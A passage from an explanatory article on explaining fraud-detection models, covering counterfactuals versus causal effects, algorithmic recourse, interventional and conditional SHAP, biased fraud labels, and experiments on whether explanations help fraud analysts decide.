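A counterfactual is easier to test than a list of important features because it makes a more definite claim. Averaging the four tests, however, would hide important differences between counterfactuals. With all the changes to the toy bank described above except the gap at £940, the switch of device and payee passes every test. The £149 and £649 counterfactuals each pass two of the four, counting test 3 as whether every smaller amount also passes. The £149 one fails one test because tiny payments bring the flag back, the £649 one fails another because a fixed rule would block it, and both fail after retraining. A score of two out of four would make them look equally good, though the bank would have released the £149 payment on the day and stopped the £649 one.

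## Separating what moves the score from what causes fraud

A counterfactual can remain valid after rescoring, under fixed rules and after retraining, and still provide no information about fraud. Reviewers need separate evidence to determine what would change the score, what a person could do about it and what would prevent the fraud.

| Question | Example | What the bank needs to know |
|---|---|---|
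| What does editing the record do to the score? | The device field changes from new to known | The model |
| What does an action do to the score? | The customer pays from an old laptop | The model, and every feature the action changes |
| What does an action do to fraud? | The bank cancels a stolen password | How fraud comes about |

Scoring an edited record shows exactly how the edit changes the classifier's score. But Fernández-Loría and colleagues warn that this need not reveal anything about causes outside the system, including those in the process that generated the data. Nobody can measure the effect of a real-world action this way, because a payment can't be rerun.

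### A new phone and a stolen account

Suppose a bank handles 100,000 payments, of which 100 are fraudulent. Eighty of the frauds come from a device the bank has not seen before, and so do 1,998 of the 99,900 genuine payments.

| | Fraudulent | Genuine | Total | Fraud rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New device | 80 | 1,998 | 2,078 | 3.85% |
| Known device | 20 | 97,902 | 97,922 | 0.02% |

Fraud is nearly 190 times as common among the new-device payments as among the others. A model with the same form as the toy that used only this feature would give it a weight of about 5.3 in z, and its forecasts would be right. But buying a phone doesn't cause fraud, and 96% of the new-device payments are genuine.

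Fraud and unfamiliar devices occur together because account takeover can lead to both. A thief who takes over an account usually uses their own phone, which the bank has never seen.

```
customer buys a phone --> new device <-- account takeover --> fraud
                              |
                              v
                         fraud score
```

A structural causal model puts such a graph into equations. It has one equation for each variable, which gives the variable's value in terms of its direct causes and of background factors that the model leaves unexplained. The sign := means that the right-hand side determines the left, and not the other way round:

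new device := 1 if takeover = 1 or new phone = 1, otherwise 0

fraud := 1 if takeover = 1 or other fraud = 1, otherwise 0

With 80 takeovers, 1,998 new phones and 20 other frauds (perhaps by somebody holding the customer's own phone), these equations reproduce the table.

An intervention sets a variable to a value in the world and lets the consequences follow. In the model, do(new device = 1) deletes the equation for the device, puts 1 in its place and leaves every other equation alone, as if the bank had handed each customer a new phone. The equation for fraud does not contain the device, so the 100 frauds remain:

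P(fraud | new device = 1) = 3.85%

P(fraud | do(new device = 1)) = 0.1%

P(fraud | do(new device = 0)) = 0.1%

The last line needs care. If the bank accepted payments only from registered phones, it would shut out thieves who use their own, and fraud would fall. But that policy would change how a takeover leads to fraud, so the second equation would no longer hold. We can therefore say whether a new device "causes" fraud only after specifying what action the bank would take.

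The table also cannot show which graph is correct. If some new phones came with a malicious app that stole passwords, new devices would cause fraud, and the four counts could be identical. A record of takeovers would help distinguish these cases. In the model above, among payments without a takeover, none of the 1,998 from new devices are fraudulent, compared with 20 of the 97,922 from known devices. But the bank doesn't have this record when a payment arrives, and it often learns of a takeover only from the fraud report that the takeover is supposed to explain.

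### What an action does to the score

Recourse is the set of steps a person can take to obtain a different decision. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, argue that researchers should search for those steps directly instead of reading them off a counterfactual. If h is the decision and x₀ the original record, the two searches are:

- **Plain counterfactual:** find the record x nearest to x₀ for which h(x) ≠ h(x₀).
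- **Recourse by intervention:** find the cheapest action A for which h(x_A) ≠ h(x₀), where x_A = F_A(F⁻¹(x₀)).

F stands for the structural equations. F⁻¹ works backwards from the person's record to the background factors that must have produced it, and F_A recomputes the record from those factors after the action has replaced some of the equations. If each background factor simply adds to its equation, a feature changes in one of two ways:

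- If the person acts on it, the new value is the old value plus the change δ.
- Otherwise, the new value is the old value + f(new values of its causes) − f(old values of its causes).

A plain counterfactual uses only the first line and holds every other feature still.

In Karimi and colleagues' example, a lender approves people whose salary plus five times their bank balance reaches $225,000. An applicant with a $75,000 salary and $25,000 in the bank has a total of $200,000. Counterfactuals that change one amount and hold the other fixed would require a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But if people save 30% of their salary, $22,500 of the applicant's balance comes from salary and $2,500 from other factors. A $10,000 raise would then also increase the balance to $28,000, bringing the total to exactly $225,000. By their measure, getting that raise takes about half the effort of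 saving an extra $5,000.

Consequences can also work against the person. For the £900 payment, the counterfactual with a known device and a known payee passes at z = −0.5. One way to make a payee known is to send £1 first. Suppose the customer had sent the £1 and then the £900 from the same laptop, which the bank knows, and that the first payment is enough for the bank to treat the payee as known.

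| | Spent in 24 hours | Payments in 24 hours | z | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited record | £1,300 | 3 | −0.5 | passes |
| £1 sent first | £1,301 | 4 | 0.001 | flagged |

The extra payment raises the count, which adds 0.5, and the bank still flags the £900. The counterfactual described the model correctly, but the most natural way of acting on it fails. Karimi and colleagues prove that, in general, changing just the features that a counterfactual changes is guaranteed to work only if those features don't affect any others.

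They also tried both searches on a German credit dataset. For a 32-year-old man whom the model rated a risky borrower, the plain search's advice was to wait six years. The advice from the search over interventions was to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period. Across 50 people with unfavourable decisions, the plain advice required 39% more change on average with one model and 65% more with another. The researchers chose the graph themselves and fitted its equations by linear regression, so the reductions hold only if the graph is right. A companion paper, *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2020), proves that recourse cannot be guaranteed without the true equations and offers methods that succeed with high probability.

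A bank has an advantage over a lender here because it computes many of the links between features itself, such as how velocity features depend on transactions. But it has no equation for how customers behave.

### What an action does to fraud

Advice can reverse a decision without improving anything. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, give the example of a hospital that admits visitors only if a model rates their risk of Covid as low. Cough drops would hide a symptom and get an infected visitor in. A vaccination would lower the risk itself. They call the changed decision acceptance and the changed reality improvement, and they look for the cheapest action a whose chance of improvement is high enough:

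γ(a) = P(Y = 1 after the action | do(a), x₀) ≥ target

Y is the true outcome, where 1 is good, and the condition no longer includes the model's decision. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2021), by the same three researchers, had required an action to improve both the prediction and the outcome. They dropped the prediction requirement because it could rule out easy actions that improve the outcome but not the prediction.

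Acceptance should still follow if the model predicts accurately after people have acted. With a threshold of t for the good outcome, the chance of acceptance is then at least (γ − t)/(1 − t), or 0.9 for γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5.

Tests on simulated data, where the true causes are known, compared the improvement-focused method with plain counterfactuals and Karimi and colleagues' method. In one setting, a model predicted programmers' skill from their qualifications and their activity on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Plain counterfactuals and Karimi and colleagues' method recommended only changes to the GitHub profile, such as uploading more work, while the improvement-focused method recommended getting a degree or experience. In the three settings where people could win acceptance by gaming the model, the first two methods improved almost nobody. Other models trained on the same data were also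 unlikely to accept people who followed those methods' advice, which matters when a bank retrains its model. The improvement-focused method's recommendations took more effort to follow.

This fits a flagged payment poorly. If Y = 1 means that the payment is genuine, the tenant's deposit from a new phone already has Y = 1, so there is nothing to improve, and changing devices will not make the thief's payment genuine. An honest customer needs a way to contest the decision by giving the bank better evidence, which König and colleagues treat as a separate goal.

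Scams are different because the customer can sometimes prevent them. If a criminal poses as the landlord, for example, the tenant could ring the real landlord before paying, but the toy model has no feature for that call.

| Action | Fraud score | Fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Honest customer pays from a known laptop | falls | unchanged |
| Thief spreads the theft over several days | falls | unchanged |
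| Customer rings the landlord to check the account number | unchanged | may fall |

A bank that judged customer advice by its effect on the score would therefore drop the most useful item in the table.

Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, show in a formula how advice comes to ignore the outcome. Their model is a weighted sum with weights w, each action has a quadratic cost C, and κ sets how strongly people respond. The best action for raising the score is:

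a* = (κ/2) C⁻¹ G_x w

The matrix G_x describes how an action's effects spread through the features. A separate term, G_y, describes the action's effect on the true outcome, but it does not appear in the formula for the recommended action, a*. The recommendation is based only on the score, so any improvement in the true outcome is incidental.

They then study what happens when the lender retrains on people who have acted on the advice. If κ is small enough, repeated retraining settles on a stable model, and on credit data the models that allowed for causal responses gave people less reason to game them. A fraud team can't count on the same result, because the people keenest to act on advice about fraud scores are thieves, and they may respond too strongly for retraining to settle.

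### True to the model or true to the data

Feature attribution runs into a version of the same problem. To measure what the device contributed, SHAP has to work out what the model would have predicted without knowing the device, and it can fill that gap in two ways. The interventional version fills in values from payments in general, whatever the rest of this payment looks like. The conditional (or observational) version fills in only values that usually go with the features already known. If S is the set of known features, the two predictions are:

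- **Interventional:** v(S) = E[f(x) | do(S)], which breaks the correlations between features.
- **Conditional:** v(S) = E[f(x) | S], which keeps them.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two agree only when the features are independent of one another, and payment features are not.

Take a model that reads only the device and adds 2.0 if it is new. Across all payments 5% come from a new device, but among payments from an unfamiliar place half do. For a payment with both, the versions disagree:

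| | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| New device | 1.90 | 1.45 |
| Unfamiliar place | 0 | 0.45 |

The average prediction is 0.1. Under the conditional version, learning the location first raises the expected score to 1.0, a gain of 0.9, because the device is then probably new. If the device comes first, the location adds nothing. The location's attribution is the average of 0.9 and 0, which is 0.45. An analyst who saw that figure might correct a wrong location in the record and be puzzled when the score did not change.

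*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) uses a similar two-feature example to argue that conditional values can mislead. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues found the same effect in a health survey of 25,535 people. They trained a mortality model without body mass index, and conditional values still assigned some credit to body mass index.

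A drawback of the interventional version is that it scores payments that cannot exist. The SHAP calculation for the £900 payment combined that amount with a typical 24-hour spending total of £120, which should have included the £900. This does no harm in a weighted sum, but a tree ensemble's score for an impossible payment is an arbitrary result of training. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) concludes that both versions have serious problems, since the conditional one requires an extra model of how the features relate.

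Chen and colleagues think the choice depends on the purpose, and they tested each version on a task that suits it. With LendingClub loans, they ranked each applicant's features with both versions, then reset up to ten of them to the average, one at a time. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk of default much faster, so it was the better guide to the model. They then used real gene measurements from leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The conditional ranking recovered more of those 40 genes.

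Interventional SHAP values are the right ones for explaining a flagged payment, because the analyst is asking about the bank's model. The gene result doesn't justify using conditional values to look for the causes of fraud. Chen and colleagues built the response out of genes, so any gene that predicted it was either a cause or correlated with one. A new device predicts fraud because account takeover produces both, and either version of SHAP would give the device a large share of the score even though it doesn't cause the fraud.

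The word "interventional" adds to the confusion because it refers to changing the model's inputs, not the customer's phone. Sarpong and Commey warn that most attributions describe associations and become causal only under assumptions that researchers rarely state.

*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) proposes splitting each feature's Shapley value into a part due to the model and a part due to dependencies between features. In the example, the device's 1.45 would split into 1.90 and −0.45, and the place's 0.45 into 0 and 0.45. An analyst could then see that the place matters only through its dependence on other features.

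### Why payment records hide the causes of fraud

To estimate how an action affects fraud, a bank has to compare outcomes with and without that action. Its records are poorly suited to this, partly because nobody finds out whether a blocked payment would have been fraudulent.

Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning* that their eBay training data for February 2026 held about 2.06 million approved payments with a known outcome and 3.91 million blocked payments without one.

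In the new-device example, suppose the bank blocks 360 of the new-device payments, 60 of them fraudulent. Its labelled data then contain 20 frauds among 1,718 new-device payments, a rate of 1.16%. That is 57 times the rate for known devices, instead of 190 times. The feature looks weaker because the bank has been using it effectively to block fraud, and a model trained only on these labels would give it too little weight.

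Fraud labels come from chargebacks, which reverse payments the cardholder did not authorise, so a blocked payment cannot produce one. Qu and colleagues had a language model write a rule for rewarding the right decision on blocked payments. Of the 14 pieces of evidence it was offered, its rule relied on two, the newest model's risk score and the type of buyer. On payments from the following April to July, the resulting system reached a precision of 55% by value at 80% recall, compared with 47% for the model in production. This is a real gain in detection, but it is weak evidence about the blocked payments, because the rule uses another model's risk score in place of the missing outcomes.

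The bank could measure directly how much fraud its blocking prevents by releasing a few blocked payments at random, though this would not show why the fraud occurs. If it released one in 20 of the 360 payments it blocks in every 100,000, about 18 would go through, about three of them fraudulent. At roughly £2,800 a case, the average loss in UK Finance's figures, that would cost about £8,400 per 100,000 payments.

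Fraud reports also arrive late. The eBay team used labels as they stood on 1 September for payments made between April and July. A bank that evaluated a July change in early August would count many unreported frauds as genuine payments. The mix of fraud changes over time too. At 80% recall, the precision of eBay's production model was 61% in April and 19% in May. If eBay had introduced a new warning screen on 1 May and compared the two months, the screen would have appeared to cause the drop.

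Thieves also react to the bank's responses. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) infers thieves' goals from past payments and lets their next move depend on the feedback to their last one. The method generates examples for training fraud detectors. When the researchers stopped matching these examples to the preceding payment history, recall fell by 3.1 percentage points for one detector and 0.45 for another. These drops are only indirect evidence that thieves adjust as they go, because they reflect the quality of the training data.

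If thieves do adjust, the graph needs an arrow from the bank's decision back to the features of the next payment, for example when a thief whose £900 payment is blocked tries £300. The structural models described above do not allow loops. Drawing a separate copy of the graph for each payment removes the loop, but the equations will still change whenever the thieves change tactics. König and colleagues list causal cycles as an open problem for every recourse method.

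Randomised trials avoid much of this. A bank could show a scam warning to half its customers, chosen at random, and later compare the fraud reported in the two groups. Both groups would face the same thieves in the same month, so the bank would need no causal graph. The trial has to be large because fraud is rare. If there are 100 frauds per 100,000 payments, the bank needs about 1.5 million payments in each group for the usual 80% chance of detecting a 10% reduction. A bank the size of the one Mestre and colleagues describe handles more than that in a day, but its trial would have to run longer because payments by the same customer are not independent.

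### Studies that call their results causal

None of the studies below ran such a trial. In *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Chou, Moreira and colleagues (2021) reviewed counterfactual algorithms that work on any model and concluded that they lack a causal foundation and can present spurious correlations as causes. This warning is fair for anyone who uses the results to predict what will happen in the world, but too harsh on methods that claim only to describe the model, as Wachter and colleagues' did. Karimi and colleagues suggest calling such explanations "contrastive", which would prevent some misunderstanding.

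*Explainable Artificial Intelligence and Causal Inference based ATM Fraud Detection* (Vivek, Ravi and colleagues, 2022) uses 746,724 transactions from an Indian bank, 12.2% of them fraudulent. Its causal inference section runs DiCE with each of DiCE's three gradient-free search methods. The section does not include a causal graph, name an action or compare outcomes.

Because the feature names were masked for privacy, the study reports its main finding as follows: changing X0 from "type 4" to "type TD" and lowering X1 makes a transaction more likely to be fraudulent. DiCE shows only that such changes can alter the classifier's output. The search methods also disagreed on the first transaction, where random sampling ranked X0 and X1 highest, while the other two methods added X3, X4 and X6. The study calls these effects on the model's output "causal", but a causal effect would not depend on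 the search algorithm.

*Detecting Fraud in Financial Networks* (2025) does something similar with cryptocurrency wallets. Its "Granger-causal" explanations identify the neighbouring wallets and transactions that drive the model's label for a target. For one non-fraudulent transaction, a small cluster of neighbours was enough to give a 0.90 probability of the non-fraud label. The explanations identify causes of the classification, but an investigator would still have to find out whether the neighbours were connected to a crime.

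The credit-rating study comes closer to a causal claim about the world. Takahashi, Shimizu and Tanaka (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations of Black-box Machine Learning Models using Causal Discovery*, trained a random forest to predict whether Shiga Bank in Japan rated each of 14,018 businesses high or low. They then used causal discovery, which infers a graph from statistical patterns in the data, to estimate how the firms' features affect one another. From the graph they calculated three scores for a change in a feature from x′ to a higher value x:

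- **Necessity:** among firms with value x and a good predicted rating, the probability that the prediction would have been bad at x′.
- **Sufficiency:** among firms with value x′ and a bad predicted rating, the probability that the prediction would have been good at x.
- **Both together:** P(good | do(x)) − P(good | do(x′)).

These are proper interventional quantities, but the outcome in each is the model's prediction. The scores concern what an action would do to the score, and not whether a firm would become a safer borrower. They also depend on the graph, and the researchers' own simulations show how much. The table gives the average error in the combined score when the relationships were linear:

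| Random variation in the data | With the discovered graph | With no graph |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.003 | 0.171 |
| Gaussian (bell-shaped) | 0.361 | 0.191 |

The discovery method, DirectLiNGAM, assumes that the variation is not Gaussian. When that assumption failed, using the discovered graph nearly doubled the error. The bank's data had no known answer to compare the scores with, so the team checked whether the graph made business sense. One of its arrows runs from a firm's capital to its total liabilities and equity, which includes capital by definition. The study identifies an effect on the prediction if its graph is right, but nobody has shown that the graph is right.

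A study of insider trading asks for the right quantity. *Detecting and Explaining Unlawful Insider Trading* (2026) uses causal forests, which group similar transactions and estimate the effect of a "treatment" within each group:

τ(x) = E[Y with treatment − Y without treatment | X = x]

The paper presents the method as a way to draw robust causal conclusions without a controlled experiment. This works only if the recorded features capture everything that influences both the treatment and the outcome. In the new-device example, those features would have to include the takeover, which the bank cannot see.

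Parkar, Gite and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative study of deep learning explainability and causal ai for fraud detection*, compared how well causal and deep learning models predict fraud. On the Bank Account Fraud datasets, two deep learning models reached 95% and 96% accuracy, while the "causal AI" models reached 60% on accuracy, precision and recall. If precision and recall were calculated for the fraud class alone, these figures imply that half of the test cases were fraudulent and that the causal models flagged 40% of the genuine ones. At those rates, a model would catch 60 frauds and raise 39,960 false positives among the 100,000 payments in the new-device example.

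The comparison does not show whether the causal models found any causes, because accuracy measures how well a model forecasts, and a correct causal effect can be useless for forecasting. König and colleagues note that features people can game, such as symptoms, are often highly predictive, so relying on them less can make a model worse. Fraud detection is an extreme case. A detector restricted to the causes of fraud would have to ignore a new device, which is an effect of account takeover, even though fraud is 190 times as likely when that signal is present. A bank should keep such features in its detector but not call them causes in its explanations.

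## Whether explanations help fraud analysts decide

An explanation that describes the model correctly, without implying anything about the causes of fraud, may still not improve analysts' decisions. Analysts already have the payment's details, the customer's history and the fraud score, and reading an explanation takes extra time. To learn whether it is worth that time, researchers have to show it for some payments, withhold it for others and compare the decisions.

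The most direct evidence comes from two linked experiments in which the same three analysts reviewed real payments to a large online retailer. Both tested feature attributions, not counterfactuals. They are still relevant because the participants review payments for a living, and because the conclusion changed when the researchers changed the mix of payments and the scoring method.

### The 2021 experiment

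In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) selected 1,300 payments, half of them fraudulent, from those the retailer's model had placed in the review band in November 2019. Analysts approved or declined 200 of them using only the payment data, and another 200 using the data and the fraud score. They then reviewed the remaining 900 with the data, the score and an explanation, which came from SHAP for 300 payments, LIME for 300 and TreeInterpreter for 300. TreeInterpreter is a method for tree ensembles that credits a feature with the change in the prediction at each split that uses it. Each explanation listed the six features with the largest contributions, in red if they raised the score and in green if they lowered it.

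| Analysts saw | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Genuine payments declined | Time per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 seconds |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 seconds |
| Score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 seconds |
| Score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 seconds |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 seconds |

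With the score, analysts took a quarter less time but were 11 percentage points less accurate. Their accuracy fell to about 50%, the same as approving every payment when half are fraudulent. Explanations appeared to recover 5 to 9 of those points, but this gain was not statistically significant, although the team that ran the later experiment described it as if it were.

The three methods also gave different reasons for the same payment's score. On average, SHAP and TreeInterpreter shared 53% of their six listed features, LIME and SHAP 41%, and LIME and TreeInterpreter 23.5%. An analyst who starts with the listed features would check different facts depending on which method the bank had installed. LIME's lists drew on only 34 of the model's 111 features, and one feature appeared in about 90% of the lists. A feature listed for nearly every payment can't help analysts tell payments apart,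 and the analysts gave LIME the lowest marks for helping them decide faster.

### The 2022 experiment

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022; shorter version at AAAI 2024) repeated the test with the same analysts and model in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*. They used 500 payments for each arm, of which 15% were fraudulent, the actual rate in the retailer's review band. Analysts could now also escalate a payment to a senior colleague, as they can at work. Two placebo arms showed explanations with no value. One listed six features picked at random, and the other listed irrelevant facts, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp or the last two digits of the internet address.

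The researchers also replaced accuracy with a measure of money lost. They estimated the cost of each mistake from customer records and the analysts' advice, as a multiple of the payment's value:

- Approving a fraud costs 3 times its value, which covers the refund, the lost goods and the risk of attracting more fraud.
- Declining a genuine payment costs 0.8 times its value. The customer has a 50% chance of abandoning the purchase and a 10% chance of never returning, and future business is worth 3 times the payment, so the cost is 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.
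- Approving a genuine payment earns 4 times its value, counting future business.

The measure, percent dollar regret, is the total cost of the mistakes divided by what the retailer would have earned from perfect decisions. The study assumed that senior analysts always decided correctly, and it added ten minutes to the decision time for each escalated payment.

| Analysts saw | Money lost | Time per payment | Accuracy | Frauds caught |
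|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 79 seconds | 76.6% | 48.6% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51 seconds | 82.2% | 49.3% |
| Score and SHAP | 9.7% | 67 seconds | 81.9% | 38.4% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 seconds | 80.9% | 40.5% |
| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 58 seconds | 83.2% | 38.7% |
| Score and random features | 9.0% | 56 seconds | 82.7% | 38.7% |
| Score and irrelevant facts | 9.7% | 62 seconds | 81.2% | 29.9% |

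This time the score made the analysts faster and more accurate, though it did not significantly reduce the money lost. About 22 of the 28 seconds saved came from fewer escalations, so the analysts themselves worked only about six seconds faster. Accuracy was one point higher with LIME than with the score alone, but no explanation produced a statistically significant change in money lost, accuracy or any other measure of correctness. SHAP slowed the analysts by about 16 seconds a payment and TreeInterpreter by about 14. With SHAP, a team that reviews 1,000 payments a day would need another four and a half hours of work each day.

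The analysts nevertheless felt more confident with explanations. They said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, 27% with SHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. A bank that chose a tool by asking its analysts would have picked LIME, the method with the highest losses.

### How the design changed the verdict

Changing the base rate and the cost of mistakes can reverse the 2021 ranking, even if analysts catch the same share of frauds and decline the same share of genuine payments. The last column gives the results for the 2021 analysts if 15% of the payments had been fraudulent, all payments had been of equal value, and the later experiment's costs had applied.

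| Analysts saw | Accuracy, half fraud (measured) | Accuracy, 15% fraud | Money lost, 15% fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 77.0% | 11.6% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 72.1% | 13.8% |
| Score and SHAP | 59.7% | 79.5% | 11.5% |
| Score and LIME | 58.6% | 80.5% | 11.7% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 78.1% | 12.4% |
| Nothing, and approved everything | 50.0% | 85.0% | 13.2% |

Analysts who see only the data are the most accurate when half the payments are fraudulent, but they are less accurate than analysts given any of the three explanations when 15% are. The financial results for data alone, SHAP and LIME are nearly the same. Accuracy is misleading here because approving every payment (last row) would be the most accurate policy at 15% fraud, but also one of the most expensive.

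Accuracy counts a missed fraud and a wrongly declined payment as equally bad, so maximising it means declining a payment only when fraud is more likely than not. With the retailer's costs, declining is better once the probability of fraud, p, exceeds about 21%, the point where 3p equals 0.8 × (1 − p). The recalculation is only a rough guide, since analysts may behave differently when they see fraud more or less often. The cost figures are also partly guesswork, but Amarasinghe and colleagues tried many other values and found no significant difference in money lost with any of them.

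The placebos tested whether any panel might help by making analysts look twice. With random features, losses were 9.0%, no worse than with the real explanations. Analysts reported being less confident with the placebos than with the real methods, and rated the information as poorer than when they had the data alone, although the data had not changed. But they did not escalate more payments or lose significantly more money.

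The finding on time is more secure than the finding on money. Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, reanalysed the data and put the loss with the score alone somewhere between 6.8% and 11.2%, so 500 payments per arm would usually reveal only differences of about five percentage points or more. The experiment would probably have missed a cut in losses from 9% to 7%, which would be well worth having. LIME's high losses may also have arisen because its arm was assigned harder payments by chance. The retailer's model on its own would have lost 16.4% on the payments in the LIME arm and 10.2% on those in the TreeInterpreter arm.

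The order of the arms causes another problem. The analysts reviewed payments with the data only, then with scores, then with explanations, starting with SHAP and ending with the placebos. They caught about half the frauds in the first two arms and between 30% and 41% in the five later arms. Each arm had only about 75 frauds, so any one drop could be chance, but the rate was lower in all five. The explanations may have distracted the analysts, or the analysts may have grown more lenient over time, since they approved 72% of payments with the data alone and 86% with the irrelevant facts.

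Counterfactuals would probably slow analysts down too, because even worthless panels took time to read. It is less certain that they would also fail to help. With a list of six contributions, the analyst has to work out which of them mattered together, whereas a counterfactual names a combination that would have changed the outcome, so it might be quicker to check. But the thief and the tenant in the toy example have the same counterfactual, so it can help only if the analyst then finds out something the model didn't know, such as whether the customer has just bought a phone.

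### Replacing the analysts with a model

Experiments with professionals are expensive, so Martin and colleagues tested random forests as a substitute. For each arm, they trained one on 1,000 payments to predict fraud from exactly what an analyst would have seen, then measured its losses on the 500 payments the analysts had reviewed in that arm.

| Information given | Simulated analyst's losses | Real analysts' losses |
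|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 9.7% | 9.2% |
| With SHAP | 8.1% | 9.7% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 7.1% | 10.0% |
| With LIME | 10.3% | 11.6% |

The margins of error overlap, so in the simulation, as in the experiment, no explanation beat the score alone. Martin and colleagues count this match as early evidence for using simulations to choose which explanations to test on people. The evidence is weak, because any test too small to detect differences would have given the same result. On individual payments, the simulated analysts predicted the real analysts' decisions no better than the retailer's fraud score did.

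A simulated analyst reads every field, never tires and can't become overconfident. It measures whether an explanation contains usable information about fraud, so it is useful for discarding bad candidates. One of its results is worth testing with people. When Martin and colleagues withheld the payment data and left only the score and six features, losses barely rose with TreeInterpreter (7.1% to 7.2%) but rose sharply with LIME (10.3% to 15.2%). A good short list of features might therefore replace much of the screen instead of adding to it.

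### What fraud staff ask for

Amarasinghe and colleagues interviewed the three analysts, who wanted to check a reason against the rest of the data and to know how often such reasons had been right before. One also wanted everything important in a single window, to avoid scrolling. One analyst ignored explanations that did not make sense and sped up as a result, while another double-checked every explanation, which may account for some of the lost time.

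*Towards Design Principles for User-Centric Explainable AI in Fraud Detection*, by Cirqueira, Helfert and Bezbradica, lists 13 tasks that fraud experts perform, such as comparing a case with earlier ones, and matches them to types of explanation. It includes counterfactuals as a way to explore how particular values affect a decision. Three experts at a European bank, interviewed for an hour each, thought the resulting design principles were quite likely to help them.

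These interviews can guide a design but can't show that it works. The experts judged written principles, and the accompanying mock-up included feature importance, similar past cases and simple rules but no counterfactuals. The retailer's analysts also felt more confident with explanations that did not improve their results. Still, both groups wanted to compare a payment with past cases. A counterfactual could offer that comparison if the bank built it from the same customer's earlier approved payments. The analyst would then see how the payment differs from the customer's habits and what changes would have cleared it.

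### Counterfactuals tested on the public

Only 7% of papers proposing a counterfactual method include any test with users, according to a finding cited in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026). Most existing experiments use students or online workers, on topics far from fraud.

*Do Explanations Improve the Quality of AI-assisted Human Decisions?* (Ibrahim, Ghassemi and Alhanai, 2023) is the study closest in form to alert review. In it, 559 online workers estimated how likely American defendants were to commit another crime before trial, each making 30 estimates with one type of display. Accuracy is scored as 1 minus the average squared error, so 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.80.

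| Workers saw | Accuracy score | Share of the gap closed between unaided workers and the model |
|---|---|---|
| Model's risk score alone | 0.76 | 56% |
| Score and all SHAP contributions | 0.76 | 54% |
| Score and largest SHAP contributions | 0.75 | 47% |
| Score and three DiCE counterfactuals, any feature may change | 0.75 | 45% |
| Score and three DiCE counterfactuals, three features may change | 0.74 | 38% |

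Workers did no better with any explanation than with the score alone, which matches the result with fraud analysts. But Ibrahim and colleagues found that when the model was wrong, workers who saw the varied set of counterfactuals, in which any feature could change, did better than those who saw only the score. No other display had this effect.

That result would matter in a review band, where the model is often wrong. But the same workers did no better overall, so they presumably lost on the model's correct predictions what they gained on its mistakes. They may simply have followed the model less. It was also one significant result among many comparisons, so it is more likely to be due to chance.

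Several workers found the counterfactuals too far from the defendant, with far more convictions or a very different age. One objected that they showed "how the algorithm could have decided differently but not why". Ibrahim and colleagues had generated them by random sampling, so better search methods would find closer examples. A bank might address the other complaint by showing a counterfactual beside the main contributions to the score. One worker used the counterfactuals to judge how close the algorithm had been to a different decision, and lowered the estimate for defendants who were nearly old enough for a lower score. An analyst might do the same with a payment that only just reached the threshold.

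Röber and colleagues tested whether counterfactuals help people more when they give ranges instead of single values. They asked 236 online workers to estimate Dutch house prices with help from a model. Some saw a counterfactual with exact values, such as a particular living area that would have lowered the predicted price by €50,000, and others saw a range for each feature. Only the workers with ranges estimated prices significantly better than those with no explanation. They also chose the model over their own judgement more often, though this effect disappeared when the researchers hid three of the ten features.

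This fits the earlier argument that a counterfactual is more informative with its limits stated. It doesn't prove that ranges are better than exact values, because the difference between those two groups was not significant. Ranges also didn't help people predict the model's estimate for a new house. People may have become more accurate because they relied more on a model that was usually more accurate than they were, and that reliance could do harm in a review band.

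Giving people more control over the search did not help either. Kölmel, Becker and colleagues ran a laboratory test with 64 students in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*. One group decided which features could change and how readily, the software chose settings at random for a second, and a third got fixed settings. All three understood the model about equally well, but the group with control reported the most mental effort and frustration. With about 21 students in each group, the test could have missed a modest benefit. Fixed settings chosen in advance look like the sensible default for a busy analyst.

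Computed measures of a counterfactual's quality, such as distance or number of changes, may be a poor substitute for such tests. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) compared seven of these measures with the ratings that 167 members of the public gave to 85 counterfactuals. Across all the data, only the trust score correlated significantly with the overall rating. The trust score is high when the changed record lies much nearer to real examples of its new class than to those of any other. Its correlation of 0.31 accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the ratings.

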